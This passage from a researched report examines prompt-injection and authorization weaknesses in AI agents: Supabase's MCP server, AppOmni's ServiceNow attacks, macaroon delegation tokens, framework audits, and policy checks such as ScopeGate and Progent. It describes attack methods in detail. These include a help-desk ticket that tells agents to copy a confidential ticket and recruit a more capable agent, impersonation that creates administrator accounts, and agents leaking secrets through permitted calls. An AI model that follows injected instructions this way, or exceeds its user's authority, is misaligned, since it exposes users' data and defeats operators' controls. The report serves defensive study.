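Supabase was more self-critical in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025). Under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", the company wrote that the wrapping and some experiments with classifiers to detect dangerous content had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. It concluded that such guardrails were not enough and that developers should never connect agents directly to production data (the live data of real users).

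It recommended connecting agents to development databases or to copies with personal data disguised. For developers who control the whole application, it also suggested separating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that acts. Everyone else should keep manual approval of tool calls on, check that no part of a call is hidden off screen, limit the available tools and log every query.

The main recommendation is sound, but many of Supabase's users would struggle to follow it. According to the same post, people who build software mainly by prompting an AI often have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. Using a copy of production data removes the danger only if the copy leaves out valid tokens as well as personal details.

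Supabase disputes part of the criticism, saying that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced". It concedes that the server may run with higher privileges and did so in this case. The row-level security policies gave the tokens no protection in the demonstration because service_role bypasses them, as Supabase's own documentation states. Supabase's claim is true only in that MCP adds no new way around the policies.

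### Warnings around query results and narrower keys

Wrapping adds almost no overhead, helps even when an agent needs broad access, and may stop many crude attacks. But a warning is only more text in the prompt, and the model may still follow the attacker's text instead. Warnings did not stop the forged role markers that Chang and colleagues tested. Supabase's tests are also weak evidence of protection against an attacker who keeps rewriting the ticket.

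In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), an online discussion with the same headline as Willison's post, a commenter compared the wrapping to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript before running it with full trust. The commenter wrote that this approach "has never, ever worked". The comparison is a little harsh, because a model, unlike a JavaScript engine, can often recognise a suspicious request, but it is a fair warning against treating the wrapping as the security boundary.

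A role with no grant on the tokens table would have stopped the theft, because PostgreSQL would have returned an error for the injected query regardless of the ticket's wording or how the model handled it.

Narrowing the key takes more work because the developer has to decide in advance which tables the agent needs. It also doesn't protect data within the permitted tables. If the role can read every message and add new ones, instructions in Ben's ticket could still make the agent copy Ana's complaint into Ben's conversation. Read-only access would block that copy, and processing Ben's ticket under Ben's row-level security policies would stop the agent from reading Ana's complaint. Warnings are most useful as a second layer, for harm that the key can't prevent without also stopping the agent from doing its job.

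### Defaults and permissions in late 2026

Supabase now hosts the MCP server itself, and developers normally connect by logging in through a browser. Three settings in the server's web address determine much of what an agent can do:

| Setting | If omitted | Narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Every project the login gives access to | One project |
| Read-only mode | The agent can write | Queries run as a read-only role |
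| Tool groups | Everything except storage | Only the groups the task needs |

In July 2025, Willison quoted documentation whose suggested configuration was read-only and limited to one project. Supabase still recommends both settings. But in an October 2026 copy of the documentation for Snap's cloud service, Supabase's ready-made address omits both unless the developer selects them. A developer who copies it unchanged gets write access to every available project.

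The server can also pause for confirmation when it detects destructive SQL, if the agent's software supports this. It probably would not have paused for the token theft, which reads one table and adds a row to another without destroying anything. Some software answers these confirmations automatically, and Supabase warns developers not to treat them as proof that a person approved the action.

The tokens that developers create for automated jobs have improved more. Supabase (2026) announced in August that developers could limit a personal access token to chosen projects and permissions. Until then, every such token could do anything its owner's account could. The limited tokens did not work with the MCP server at first. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, as it stood on 1 December 2026, lists the permission that each MCP tool needs and says that tokens created in the web dashboard are limited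 by default. Developers can still create a full-access token, which also covers projects they create or join later.

These permissions would not have stopped the agent from accessing integration_tokens. The tool that runs SQL requires permission to read the database, and that permission cannot be limited to individual tables or rows. A developer who wants to exclude the tokens table has to restrict access to it in PostgreSQL and connect the agent through a role that is subject to the restriction.

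Supabase has a separate MCP server for an application's own users, which works through the application's REST API. In its September 2025 plans, the company described this approach as a way to use existing permissions and row-level security policies. This server is a better choice for a customer-facing assistant than the main one, which acts with the developer's permissions. Supabase tells developers not to give the main server to customers.

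Supabase softened its advice on production data during 2026. In May, it told developers not to connect the server to production and said the server was only for development and testing. The October version permits a connection when a task requires evidence from production, with one project, read-only mode, few tools and the narrowest possible query. This is probably closer to what developers do, but it makes the settings more important.

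The newer advice also covers agents that monitor a live database unattended. These agents can't ask for approval during a run, so Supabase advises developers to approve only read-only tools for a single project in advance. If the agent finds something that needs changing, it should stop and report a recommendation to a person.

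## ServiceNow agents acting with an administrator's rights

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025), its AI agents run their tools as the logged-in user, which is the purpose of a user-scoped credential. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the firm AppOmni, still found two ways for somebody with few or no rights to become an administrator. One began with instructions in a help-desk ticket and the other with a faulty login.

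### A ticket that recruited a second agent

AppOmni published the ticket attack in November 2025. Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises help-desk tickets. The other can read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets.

Costello then created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. In a ticket, this user instructed any agent reading it to copy the description of a confidential ticket into this one before finishing its job, and to look for a more capable agent if necessary. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, ServiceNow's software handed the copying to the second agent. The ordinary user then opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

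In other tests, more complex instructions made an agent assign the administrator role to the attacker's account. When the system could send email, Costello could also extract data that way.

Three default settings let agents recruit each other. The language models ServiceNow offered supported "agent discovery", which searches for a suitable agent when another can't finish a task alone. Agents in the same channel automatically joined the same team. ServiceNow also marked each agent as discoverable when an administrator published it. Putting two agents in one chat window was therefore enough to let each call on the other.

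The attack also required tools that ran without a person's approval. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists a setting, off by default, that lets whole workflows run unattended. AppOmni advises companies to require approval for powerful tools and to put agents with different jobs on separate teams. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

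### Why ServiceNow's injection protection did not help

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout Costello's tests. As ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025) explains, the feature detects and logs suspected attacks, and blocks them only if an administrator selects that option. AppOmni doesn't say whether Costello had selected it, so the detector may have missed the ticket or may have logged the attack without blocking it.

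Even with blocking on, the protection depends on another language model recognising the attack. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026) says this model learned from known techniques, such as role playing and orders to ignore other instructions, and may not catch every attempt. Costello's ticket presented the copying as a step the agent had to complete first, which is similar to a normal note on a help-desk ticket.

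ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello largely agreed about the cause, telling The Hacker News that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. ServiceNow's answer is accurate but not very reassuring, because AppOmni found that most users, and even platform administrators, don't know the components behind agent discovery exist, so few would have thought to change the defaults.

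There is no sign that anyone used the attack on a real company. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, lists it as risk research rather than an incident.

### Access checks that all gave the right answer

ServiceNow's access rules did stop the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket directly. They also gave the correct answer at every step of the attack:

| Step | Whose rights applied | Result |
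|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the attacker's ticket | The administrator's | Allowed |
| An agent reads the confidential ticket | The administrator's | Allowed |
| An agent writes the text into the attacker's ticket | The administrator's | Allowed |
| The attacker opens their own ticket | The attacker's | Allowed |

The administrator may read and change both tickets, so this is not a confused deputy under Siu and colleagues' condition. Nothing checked whether the attacker, who wrote the instruction, had the right to take the action it caused, or whether a summary required a second ticket.

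A user-scoped credential limited an injection to one medical record for the patient using the medical assistant, but for an administrator the limit may be the whole system, so the credential provides almost no protection. The attacker doesn't have to find an administrator, because the staff who read help-desk tickets have more access than the people who write them.

### BodySnatcher: a login flaw with agents behind it

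Costello's other attack, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, let an outsider who knew a user's email address send requests as that user, without prompt injection.

The flaw was in connections to Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. Companies connect it to services such as Slack so that employees can order a laptop or report a fault without logging in to ServiceNow. The outside service sends a secret to show that the connection is genuine. ServiceNow then identifies which employee is writing, a step called account linking.

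When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it gave every customer's system the same secret. It also linked each message to an account by email address, without requiring a password or a second proof of identity. An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.

AppOmni judged that this flaw alone posed a fairly small risk. Virtual Agent could only follow workflows that a developer had written, and its replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. The worst Costello could do was send the support staff a misleading request in an administrator's name.

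Agents made the same flaw far more serious. Costello found that an internal workflow could start any active agent, including agents the customer had never made available in a chat channel. One of ServiceNow's example agents could create records in any table, and it had the same identifier on every customer's system. Costello asked this agent to create a user account and assign it the administrator role. Costello then set the account's password through the normal "forgot password" page.

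Assigning the role required the new account's identifier, which Costello could not see because no replies came back. The agent had just created the account, so it could use the identifier itself and complete both steps from one request.

The tool required approval before each change, but this gave no protection against an attacker impersonating the administrator who was asked to approve. Costello waited a few seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed.

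ServiceNow did not require proof that the sender controlled the administrator's account. Better resistance to injection would not have helped, because the request arrived as a user's instruction and the named user was entitled to make it. User-scoped credentials would not have helped either, because ServiceNow had identified the wrong user.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates it 9.3 out of 10, or critical. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. According to The Hacker News, ServiceNow fixed most of its hosted systems on 30 October and supplied patches to customers who run their own. ServiceNow also replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. The catalogue entry followed on 12 January 2026.

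CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in the MITRE entry on 14 January. However, an attacker's requests would have run under a real administrator's identity and might have been hard to notice.

### Giving an agent fewer rights than its user

In both attacks, the agents had far more permissions than their tasks required. ServiceNow now lets administrators reduce an agent's permissions with a feature called role masking. A role is a named bundle of permissions, and a masked agent gets only those of its user's roles that are also on an approved list (ServiceNow, *Role masking in AI agents*, 2026).

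The limits can accumulate as a workflow starts an agent and the agent uses a tool. Let *U* be the user's roles, *W* the workflow's approved list and *A* the agent's. The agent then runs with

U ∩ W ∩ A.

Some tools can have their own role list, which narrows the set further. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) adds that the system checks whether the remaining roles are allowed to use each component before it starts. A mask can remove roles but never add one the user lacks.

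If a company had left the administrator role off the list for the agent that edits records, the agent probably could not have created new administrators in either attack, even when an administrator appeared to be asking. The confidential ticket could still have been copied, because a role that lets an agent read and update tickets normally covers both tickets.

The protection also has to be set up. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* explains that an agent has all of its user's roles unless an administrator selects a shorter list. Newly activated ServiceNow systems deny access to agents until an administrator grants it, but that rule controls who may start an agent, and the administrator in the ticket attack was allowed to start one.

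An administrator can also give a workflow its own fixed identity, which may have more rights than the person using it. Masks don't apply to that identity. If the workflow calls an agent that has a mask, ServiceNow narrows the workflow's roles instead of the person's, so the person's own limits have no effect, much as with a service credential.

### How a read-only task turns into a payment

The same loss can happen when one agent gives work to another. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the finance agent paid a stranger because the first agent had not passed on the user's read-only restriction.

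Surapani and colleagues call it authority drift when the permission at the end of a chain of agents is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one the user gave. Drift is likely because agents often hand over work in ordinary language. The first agent summarises the job for the next one, and the summary can easily omit a restriction.

They propose four conditions for requests between agents:

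- The request proves who sent it and who should receive it.
- Each handoff narrows the permission instead of copying it.
- The receiving agent applies its own policy before it accepts the task and again before it uses a tool.
- The logs let an auditor connect the steps without revealing more than necessary.

If the payment service had enforced narrowing, it would have blocked the payment, because permission to read the invoices cannot be narrowed into permission to pay one.

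OAuth token exchange, which the hospital could use for its medical assistant, doesn't guarantee this narrowing. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't by itself reduce the authority passed along it. The standard doesn't specify which permissions to remove at each handoff or restrict combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a private file and then sending an email.

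### Tokens that can only lose permissions

A token can enforce the narrowing with cryptography. In a macaroon, the best-known design, the token contains a list of restrictions and a signature. The authorization server starts with a secret key *K* and a task, such as reading the inbox. Each new restriction produces a new signature from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, task)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first restriction)

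s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second restriction)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message to produce a code. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code. An agent that passes on a token includes all the restrictions but only the latest signature.

Suppose the server limits the first agent to reading, which gives *s₁*. The first agent adds a restriction to messages from this week, calculates *s₂* and passes the token to the finance agent. The finance agent can add a third restriction. It can't remove the second, because it would need *s₁* and can't recover it from *s₂*. The receiving service has *K*, so it can recalculate the signatures and refuse any action that breaks a restriction. If *Aᵢ* is the set of actions permitted after *i* restrictions, then

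A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂.

This prevents the payment only if the payment service requires such a token. If the finance agent can still use its own payment credential, narrowing the token won't stop the payment.

Two recent designs apply the idea to agents. In *CAPMAS* (2026), agents narrow macaroons themselves without contacting a central server at each handoff. In *AgentCap* (2026), every agent that delegates must sign the new token, and the system treats a request for wider permission as malformed. Before allowing an action, the system checks every link in the delegation chain, including whether anyone has revoked it. Administrators set which types of agent may delegate to which others and how long a chain may be.

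Choosing the restrictions is harder than enforcing them. *CAPMAS* argues that software can't always work out the minimum permissions a request needs, because no finite list of permissions can cover everything people might ask for in ordinary language. Its method searches for the permissions that best match the request, which takes less computation than asking a language model to write them but can still select too many or too few.

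For ServiceNow's ticket agent, a suitably limited token would permit only reading one ticket and changing its category. The attempt to read the confidential ticket would then fail, even though the administrator could read it. The software would have to create this token before the agent saw the ticket, because an agent that had already read the attacker's text might request a broader token, and an administrator's rights would cover almost any request.

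### What agent frameworks provide by default

Developers usually build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that connect models to tools and to other models. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined whether popular frameworks limit what a compromised agent can do. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and considered four threats: misuse of a permission the agent holds, reuse of a stolen credential, access to permissions outside the task, and a compromised second agent with too much access. They drew up eight requirements, including narrower permissions at each handoff and decisions made outside the model.

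| Framework or standard | Method | Threats prevented by default | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a test program | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Read the code | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Read the code | None | None |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 | Read the specification | One of four, partly | One fully, five partly |

The LangGraph test used a script in place of a model, which was reasonable because it tested whether the framework would stop a bad call. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so these results mostly describe work that developers have to do themselves. MCP does better because it uses short-lived tokens that are each restricted to one server, but it doesn't narrow permissions between agents.

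Some of the ratings are matters of judgement. Dantuluri and Sundi give MCP different ratings for key rotation, revocation and audit records in their two tables. Both work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents.

They then built a broker of about 160 lines of code. At each handoff it issues a new token that has fewer permissions, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. In 2,000 simulated handoffs, a compromised second agent could take all 8,100 actions in the environment with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. That average reflects the size of the simulated tasks. The more useful result is that this average would stay the same if the company added thousands of new systems, whereas the shared credential would give access to all of them.

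The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, but this is weak evidence because random forgeries almost never match an HMAC signature. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a language model call. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet tested the broker with a live model or connected it to any of the frameworks.

They report that the broker blocks confused deputies, which they define as agents led to misuse authority they legitimately hold. However, it blocks them only when the misuse falls outside the delegated task. If the user had asked the finance agent to pay this month's suppliers, its token would permit payments, and an injected invoice might still cause it to pay the wrong account.

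### A pipeline with a compromised reviewer

Some systems use one agent to approve what another proposes. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls the reviewing agent.

Their system has four parts. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code without a model, passes each task to a Researcher that gathers information. A Validator approves or rejects the task, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and Validator used Google's Gemma 4 31B model. The team used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran each set three times.

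The Executor could itself require a signed token, valid once and for one task, and compare the proposed action with a fixed policy. Safin and colleagues tried two attacks with these checks off and on. In the first, a forged approval, they replaced the Validator with code that approved everything and had the key for signing tokens. In the second, they put a false claim of prior approval in a document that the Researcher read.

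| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval | On | 0% | 0% |
| False claim in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| False claim in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |

The 100% in the first row follows from the design, because there was no other check between the Validator and the database. The document attack never caused an unsafe action, but its false claim led the Validator to reject about half of the legitimate tasks. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% is probably due to chance, since the Executor's checks only apply after the Validator approves a task.

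Safin and colleagues then repeated the forged approval with one check at a time, in a single run of 60 tasks. The policy alone stopped every unsafe task, but the signed token alone stopped none, because the compromised Validator could sign anything.

Signed tokens can still stop an attacker who lacks the key from forging or reusing an approval, though the experiment didn't test that. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, the broker keeps the signing key, so a compromised agent can't create new permissions. Similar systems should keep the key away from every agent that reads outside text.

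The policy's perfect score also calls for some caution, because in the main tests the policy copied the labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the results. When they repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources instead of those labels, the policy still blocked every unsafe task. But the same team wrote both the tasks and the list, and real companies rarely have such a clean division between safe and unsafe requests.

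An extra model call removed claims of prior approval before they reached the Validator, which cut the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy still blocked them. The false claims were conspicuous, so a subtler attack might have got more approvals from the Validator. It could not have changed the policy's decisions, because the policy doesn't use the documents as input. This also means the policy can't detect when a permitted action is one the user didn't want.

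## Checking every tool call against a fixed policy

In the pipeline that Safin and colleagues tested, a fixed policy blocked every unsafe task even when an attacker controlled the agent that approved the work. Developers usually have to add such a check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined three common packages for building agents and found that none checks by default whether the values in a tool call are allowed. The paper proposes a control called ScopeGate to add this check.

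### A valid account number that belongs to the attacker

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that reads the shop's email and can pay its takings into a bank account. The payout tool takes an account number and an amount. An attacker sends an email that looks like a routine notice of new bank details, and the model proposes a payout to the attacker's account.

Per-call authorization would block this call by checking the account number against the accounts the shop has approved. Capability gating, which means deciding in advance which tools an agent may use, does not stop it, because the assistant is supposed to make payouts. Neither does a format check, because the account number has the right length and type.

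If the software runs every well-formed call, the model's output in effect determines both what the software does and whether it is allowed. The attacker's email can influence that output, which makes the payout code a confused deputy, a program whose authority an attacker can misuse.

### What three frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for code that checks a tool call's argument values after the model proposes the call and before the tool acts, and that blocks any call it can't confirm is allowed.

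| Software | Limit on tools | Treatment of argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The developer's list of tools | Usually checks the format, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | The developer's list of tools | Passes the values to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of permitted actions and the limits of the Stripe key | Forwards amounts, customers and web addresses |

LangChain lets developers require a person's approval for tool calls, but this is off by default. Developers can also attach functions that observe each call, but the tool still runs if one of these functions returns a refusal. When a model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex sends the model an error message but doesn't raise a security alert.

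Mellafe Zuvic does not classify any of this as a vulnerability, because the frameworks leave authorization to the developer. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may have further checks. For LangGraph, the finding is consistent with Dantuluri and Sundi's test, in which the framework prevented none of their four threats by default.

To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic sent a fixed hostile call through LangChain's normal code, which was connected to a simulated merchant account. The call replaced the shop's payout account with the attacker's. ScopeGate blocked the same call before the tool ran.

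### How often models attempt such calls

The missing check matters because models regularly propose unauthorized calls. In a companion benchmark of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic measured how often each one attempted such a call after reading injected text. The average rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. These rates cover only attempts, because the test environment blocked any real effect.

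Individual models differed widely within both groups. GPT-4o mini attempted the unauthorized call every time and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some flagships also had high rates. The wording of the attack also mattered. In separate tests by Mellafe Zuvic, replacing a crude demand with text that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task raised the rate from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7 and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large.

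The split between cheaper models and flagships is based on price and suitability for heavy use, not on knowledge of which models companies use. A business that handles thousands of routine emails has a good reason to choose a cheaper model, but if it does, it can't assume that the low attack success rates in the leading models' system cards apply to its assistant.

### ScopeGate's stages

ScopeGate is code that runs between the model and the tools. It checks each proposed call against a policy the operator wrote in advance and returns "allow" or "deny", without using a model.

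One stage requires an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended payment. If a program sends the same payment twice, a service that supports these keys can recognise the label and ignore the repeat. The application must supply the key, so the model can't invent one.

Suppose the shop's policy permits payouts only to its own account, up to $500 each, and requires a key. The table shows two proposed $200 payouts, one to the shop and one to the attacker.

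| Stage | Check | Payout to the shop | Payout to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool scope | The policy lists this tool | Passes | Passes |
| Allowed values | The account is on the approved list | Passes | Refused |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a real number from 0 to 500 | Passes | Not reached |
| Protection against repeats | The application has supplied a key | Passes | Not reached |
| Default denial | The call has passed every earlier stage | Allowed | Not reached |

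ScopeGate also refuses a call if its own code fails during a check. Otherwise an attacker could get a payment through by finding an input that makes the check crash.

An early prototype had a mistake of this general kind. Computers can represent the result of an undefined calculation with a value called NaN, for "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is larger than another number is false. The prototype refused amounts above the ceiling, so it accepted NaN. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is finite and within the permitted range, which excludes NaN.

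An operator can put ScopeGate inside the application, in a separate program beside it, or at a gateway that handles traffic for many agents. The location makes no difference as long as every call that can change something goes through the check. An agent that can get the payment key in its sandbox could bypass the check.

### Why the policy must not come from the model

ScopeGate protects the shop because the attacker's email can change the account number the model proposes but not the shop's approved list. If the model could also write the list, this protection would disappear, because the same email could cause the model to approve the attacker's account and then pay it.

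Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy stay unchanged during a conversation. These requirements are easy to violate by accident. For example, a shop might load its approved accounts from a supplier database and also give the assistant a tool that adds suppliers. The assistant could then extend its own permissions.

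The rule even forbids operators from using a model to draft the policy before the agent goes live. That seems stricter than necessary if a person checks every line of the draft, but people often skip that check.

An advantage of a separate policy is that it can block a bad call regardless of the cause. ScopeGate refuses the payout whether an attacker injected text into an email or tampered with the model in training so that a certain phrase triggers a payment. It doesn't detect the tampering or affect what the model writes to a user.

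Under this policy, the shop can't change its bank details by asking the assistant. Someone has to update the approved list outside the conversation, which is inconvenient but probably right for a bank account.

### How much the tests prove

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed ways of getting around ScopeGate, such as look-alike letters in an account number, invisible characters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. None worked. GLM-5.2 then acted as an attacker for 40 rounds, learning after each refusal which stage had stopped it. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed calls and two produced harmless ones.

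These results are good evidence that the code implements its rules correctly. They are weaker evidence that the control would stop determined attackers, because one person wrote both it and the fixed tests, the payments were simulated, and 40 rounds is not many. Still, an exact comparison with a short list leaves an attacker little to exploit.

ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test. With so few calls, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about one in four. Surapani and colleagues argue that evaluations of least privilege should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Operators may turn off a check that blocks too much legitimate work.

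The published decision procedure also has two gaps. First, the money ceiling applies to each call separately, so it doesn't limit the total. A customer on the approved list could receive many refunds just under the ceiling, unless the application restricts how many idempotency keys it issues. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system that closes this gap by recording earlier calls. Its policies can include a quota, and an attempt counts toward the quota even if the tool then fails.

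Second, the procedure doesn't use the identity of the person making the request. For the medical assistant, the operator would need a separate list of permitted records for each login session, or a user-scoped credential.

### Arguments that no list can settle

An operator can list approved bank accounts in a policy, but not every acceptable reply to a customer. The text of an email is also a tool-call argument, and it can contain another customer's address or a stolen password. Shell commands and database queries have the same problem, so a narrower database role would limit an agent like the one in the Supabase case better than a list of approved queries.

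*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested what agents put into tool-call arguments. The agents were allowed to read protected data, but an explicit policy restricted how they could use it. In 40 of 90 restricted sessions, they violated the policy by including the data in a tool call. A call can therefore have the right format and use a permitted tool but still disclose protected data.

*ToolFence* (2026) sorts arguments into three classes: those fixed before the task begins, those that must come from a specified field in the result of a specified tool, and those the model may choose freely. Only arguments that give no authority can be in the third class. A user who asks an agent to pay an invoice may not know the supplier's account number, so the rules could require it to come from the account field of an invoice record.

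This is more flexible than a fixed list, but the invoice itself may be fraudulent. *Agenra* warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. The account number would then come from the correct field and still be wrong. The text of an email doesn't fit well into any of the three classes, because the model has to be free to write it, yet the text can contain secrets.

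### Deriving narrower permissions for each task

A fixed policy has to permit everything the agent may ever need, which is far more than it needs for one task. Two research systems derive a smaller set of permissions for each task.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish. The agent submits a plan of the functions it intends to call, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. Let *x(v)* be 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

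Σ cost(v) · x(v),

with the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it opens. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the smallest total, because several scopes can permit the same function. This is true of 24 of the 37 functions in Google Calendar.

MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have. In one example, a user wants to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. The new plan requires permission to delete messages, so the user sees a request for full access to Gmail and can refuse it.

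The solver calculates the minimum permissions that the agent's plan needs, which may be more than the user's task needs. If an injection has already added a deletion to the plan, the minimum includes permission to delete, and only the user's refusal prevents the deletion. Counting functions is also a rough measure of danger, since a scope that opens one destructive function scores lower than one that opens ten harmless functions. Zhu and colleagues let operators use a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-scoring set is unique.

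The solver still did better than language models on the same task. Leading commercial models of 2025 found the smallest set for 70–83% of requests, and open models for 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to real products and found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 functions but needed only 32, and the extra access let it change and delete mail.

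*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks argument values. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task, such as "search only for emails from Alice with this subject". Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't mention.

The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if

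A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver for logical formulas tests this condition. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the policy. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval from a person or under a rule the operator has chosen.

Suppose Alice's email asks the user to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The policy must expand to let the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can shrink to allow posts only to that name. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent could follow it only if the policy expanded again to allow sending email, and somebody can refuse that expansion.

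On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. For these tests, Shi and colleagues configured Progent to accept every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver therefore blocked none of them, and the improvement came from the policies that the model, GPT-4o, wrote. The first policy, without later changes, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

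Progent breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of a policy may come from a model. The model's first draft of the policy is relatively safe because the model has seen only the user's request and the list of tools, though the request can be a weak point if the user has pasted in somebody else's text. Later changes are riskier because they depend on tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because malicious tool results could loosen its policy. The approval step addresses this only if the operator doesn't approve everything automatically.

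| | ScopeGate | MiniScope | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the permissions | The operator | A solver, from the agent's plan | A model, from the user's request |
| Check on argument values | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payout to the attacker's account | Refused | Allowed once the user permits payouts | Refused if the task's policy specifies the account |

Zhu and colleagues chose the coarser limit deliberately, because they expect people who have to approve every recipient to stop reading the requests.

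An operator can also combine a fixed policy with one that the model writes for the task. In Progent, the operator's rules apply first, and the model's policy can't permit a call that those rules forbid. An operator could put the approved bank accounts in the fixed policy and let the model narrow everything else.

### Permitted steps that leak secrets together

A check on each call can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Elad Meged of Novee Security found such combinations in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. Meged tested them on the companies' own code projects, where the agents handled text from strangers.

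In the Anthropic case, the software approved a command because it appeared only to read information. It then posted the command's output in a public discussion, as it normally did. Each step was acceptable alone, but together they published secrets. Anthropic fixed each route that Meged reported and paid a bounty, and Meged then found another. The last route needed no connection to an attacker's server.

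ScopeGate might not have stopped this leak. Its policy could permit both the command that read the secret and the public comment, and no list of allowed values can determine whether the comment's text is safe. An operator could prevent the leak with a rule about the order of calls, such as one that bars a job from publishing anything after it has read a secret. Where the job can run without secrets, it is simpler to keep them out, which is the fix Cline's bot needed.

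*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) formally describes how a sequence of individually permitted actions can violate a policy for the system as a whole. The violation may even depend on two separate runs that each follow the rules. The paper proves that a monitor can't detect any violation of this kind if it examines one run at a time and never flags a run that follows the rules. Remembering earlier calls helps such a monitor with sequences inside one run, but not with violations that depend on two.

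SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes the OpenAI case, in which a workflow used Codex to look for duplicate issues. An attacker could make the first agent leave behind a file whose contents the next agent treated as trusted instructions. The sandbox protected certain files but did not block this route.

Google's case was different because Gemini CLI had a suitable rule but did not enforce it. Operators could limit the agent to particular shell commands.

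GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) explains that Gemini CLI ignored limits on which commands it could run when it was in a mode that runs tools without asking. An operator who had permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted all of them. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it also trusted settings files in the project folder, which an outsider could supply through a proposed change. The advisory was published on 24 April 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1.

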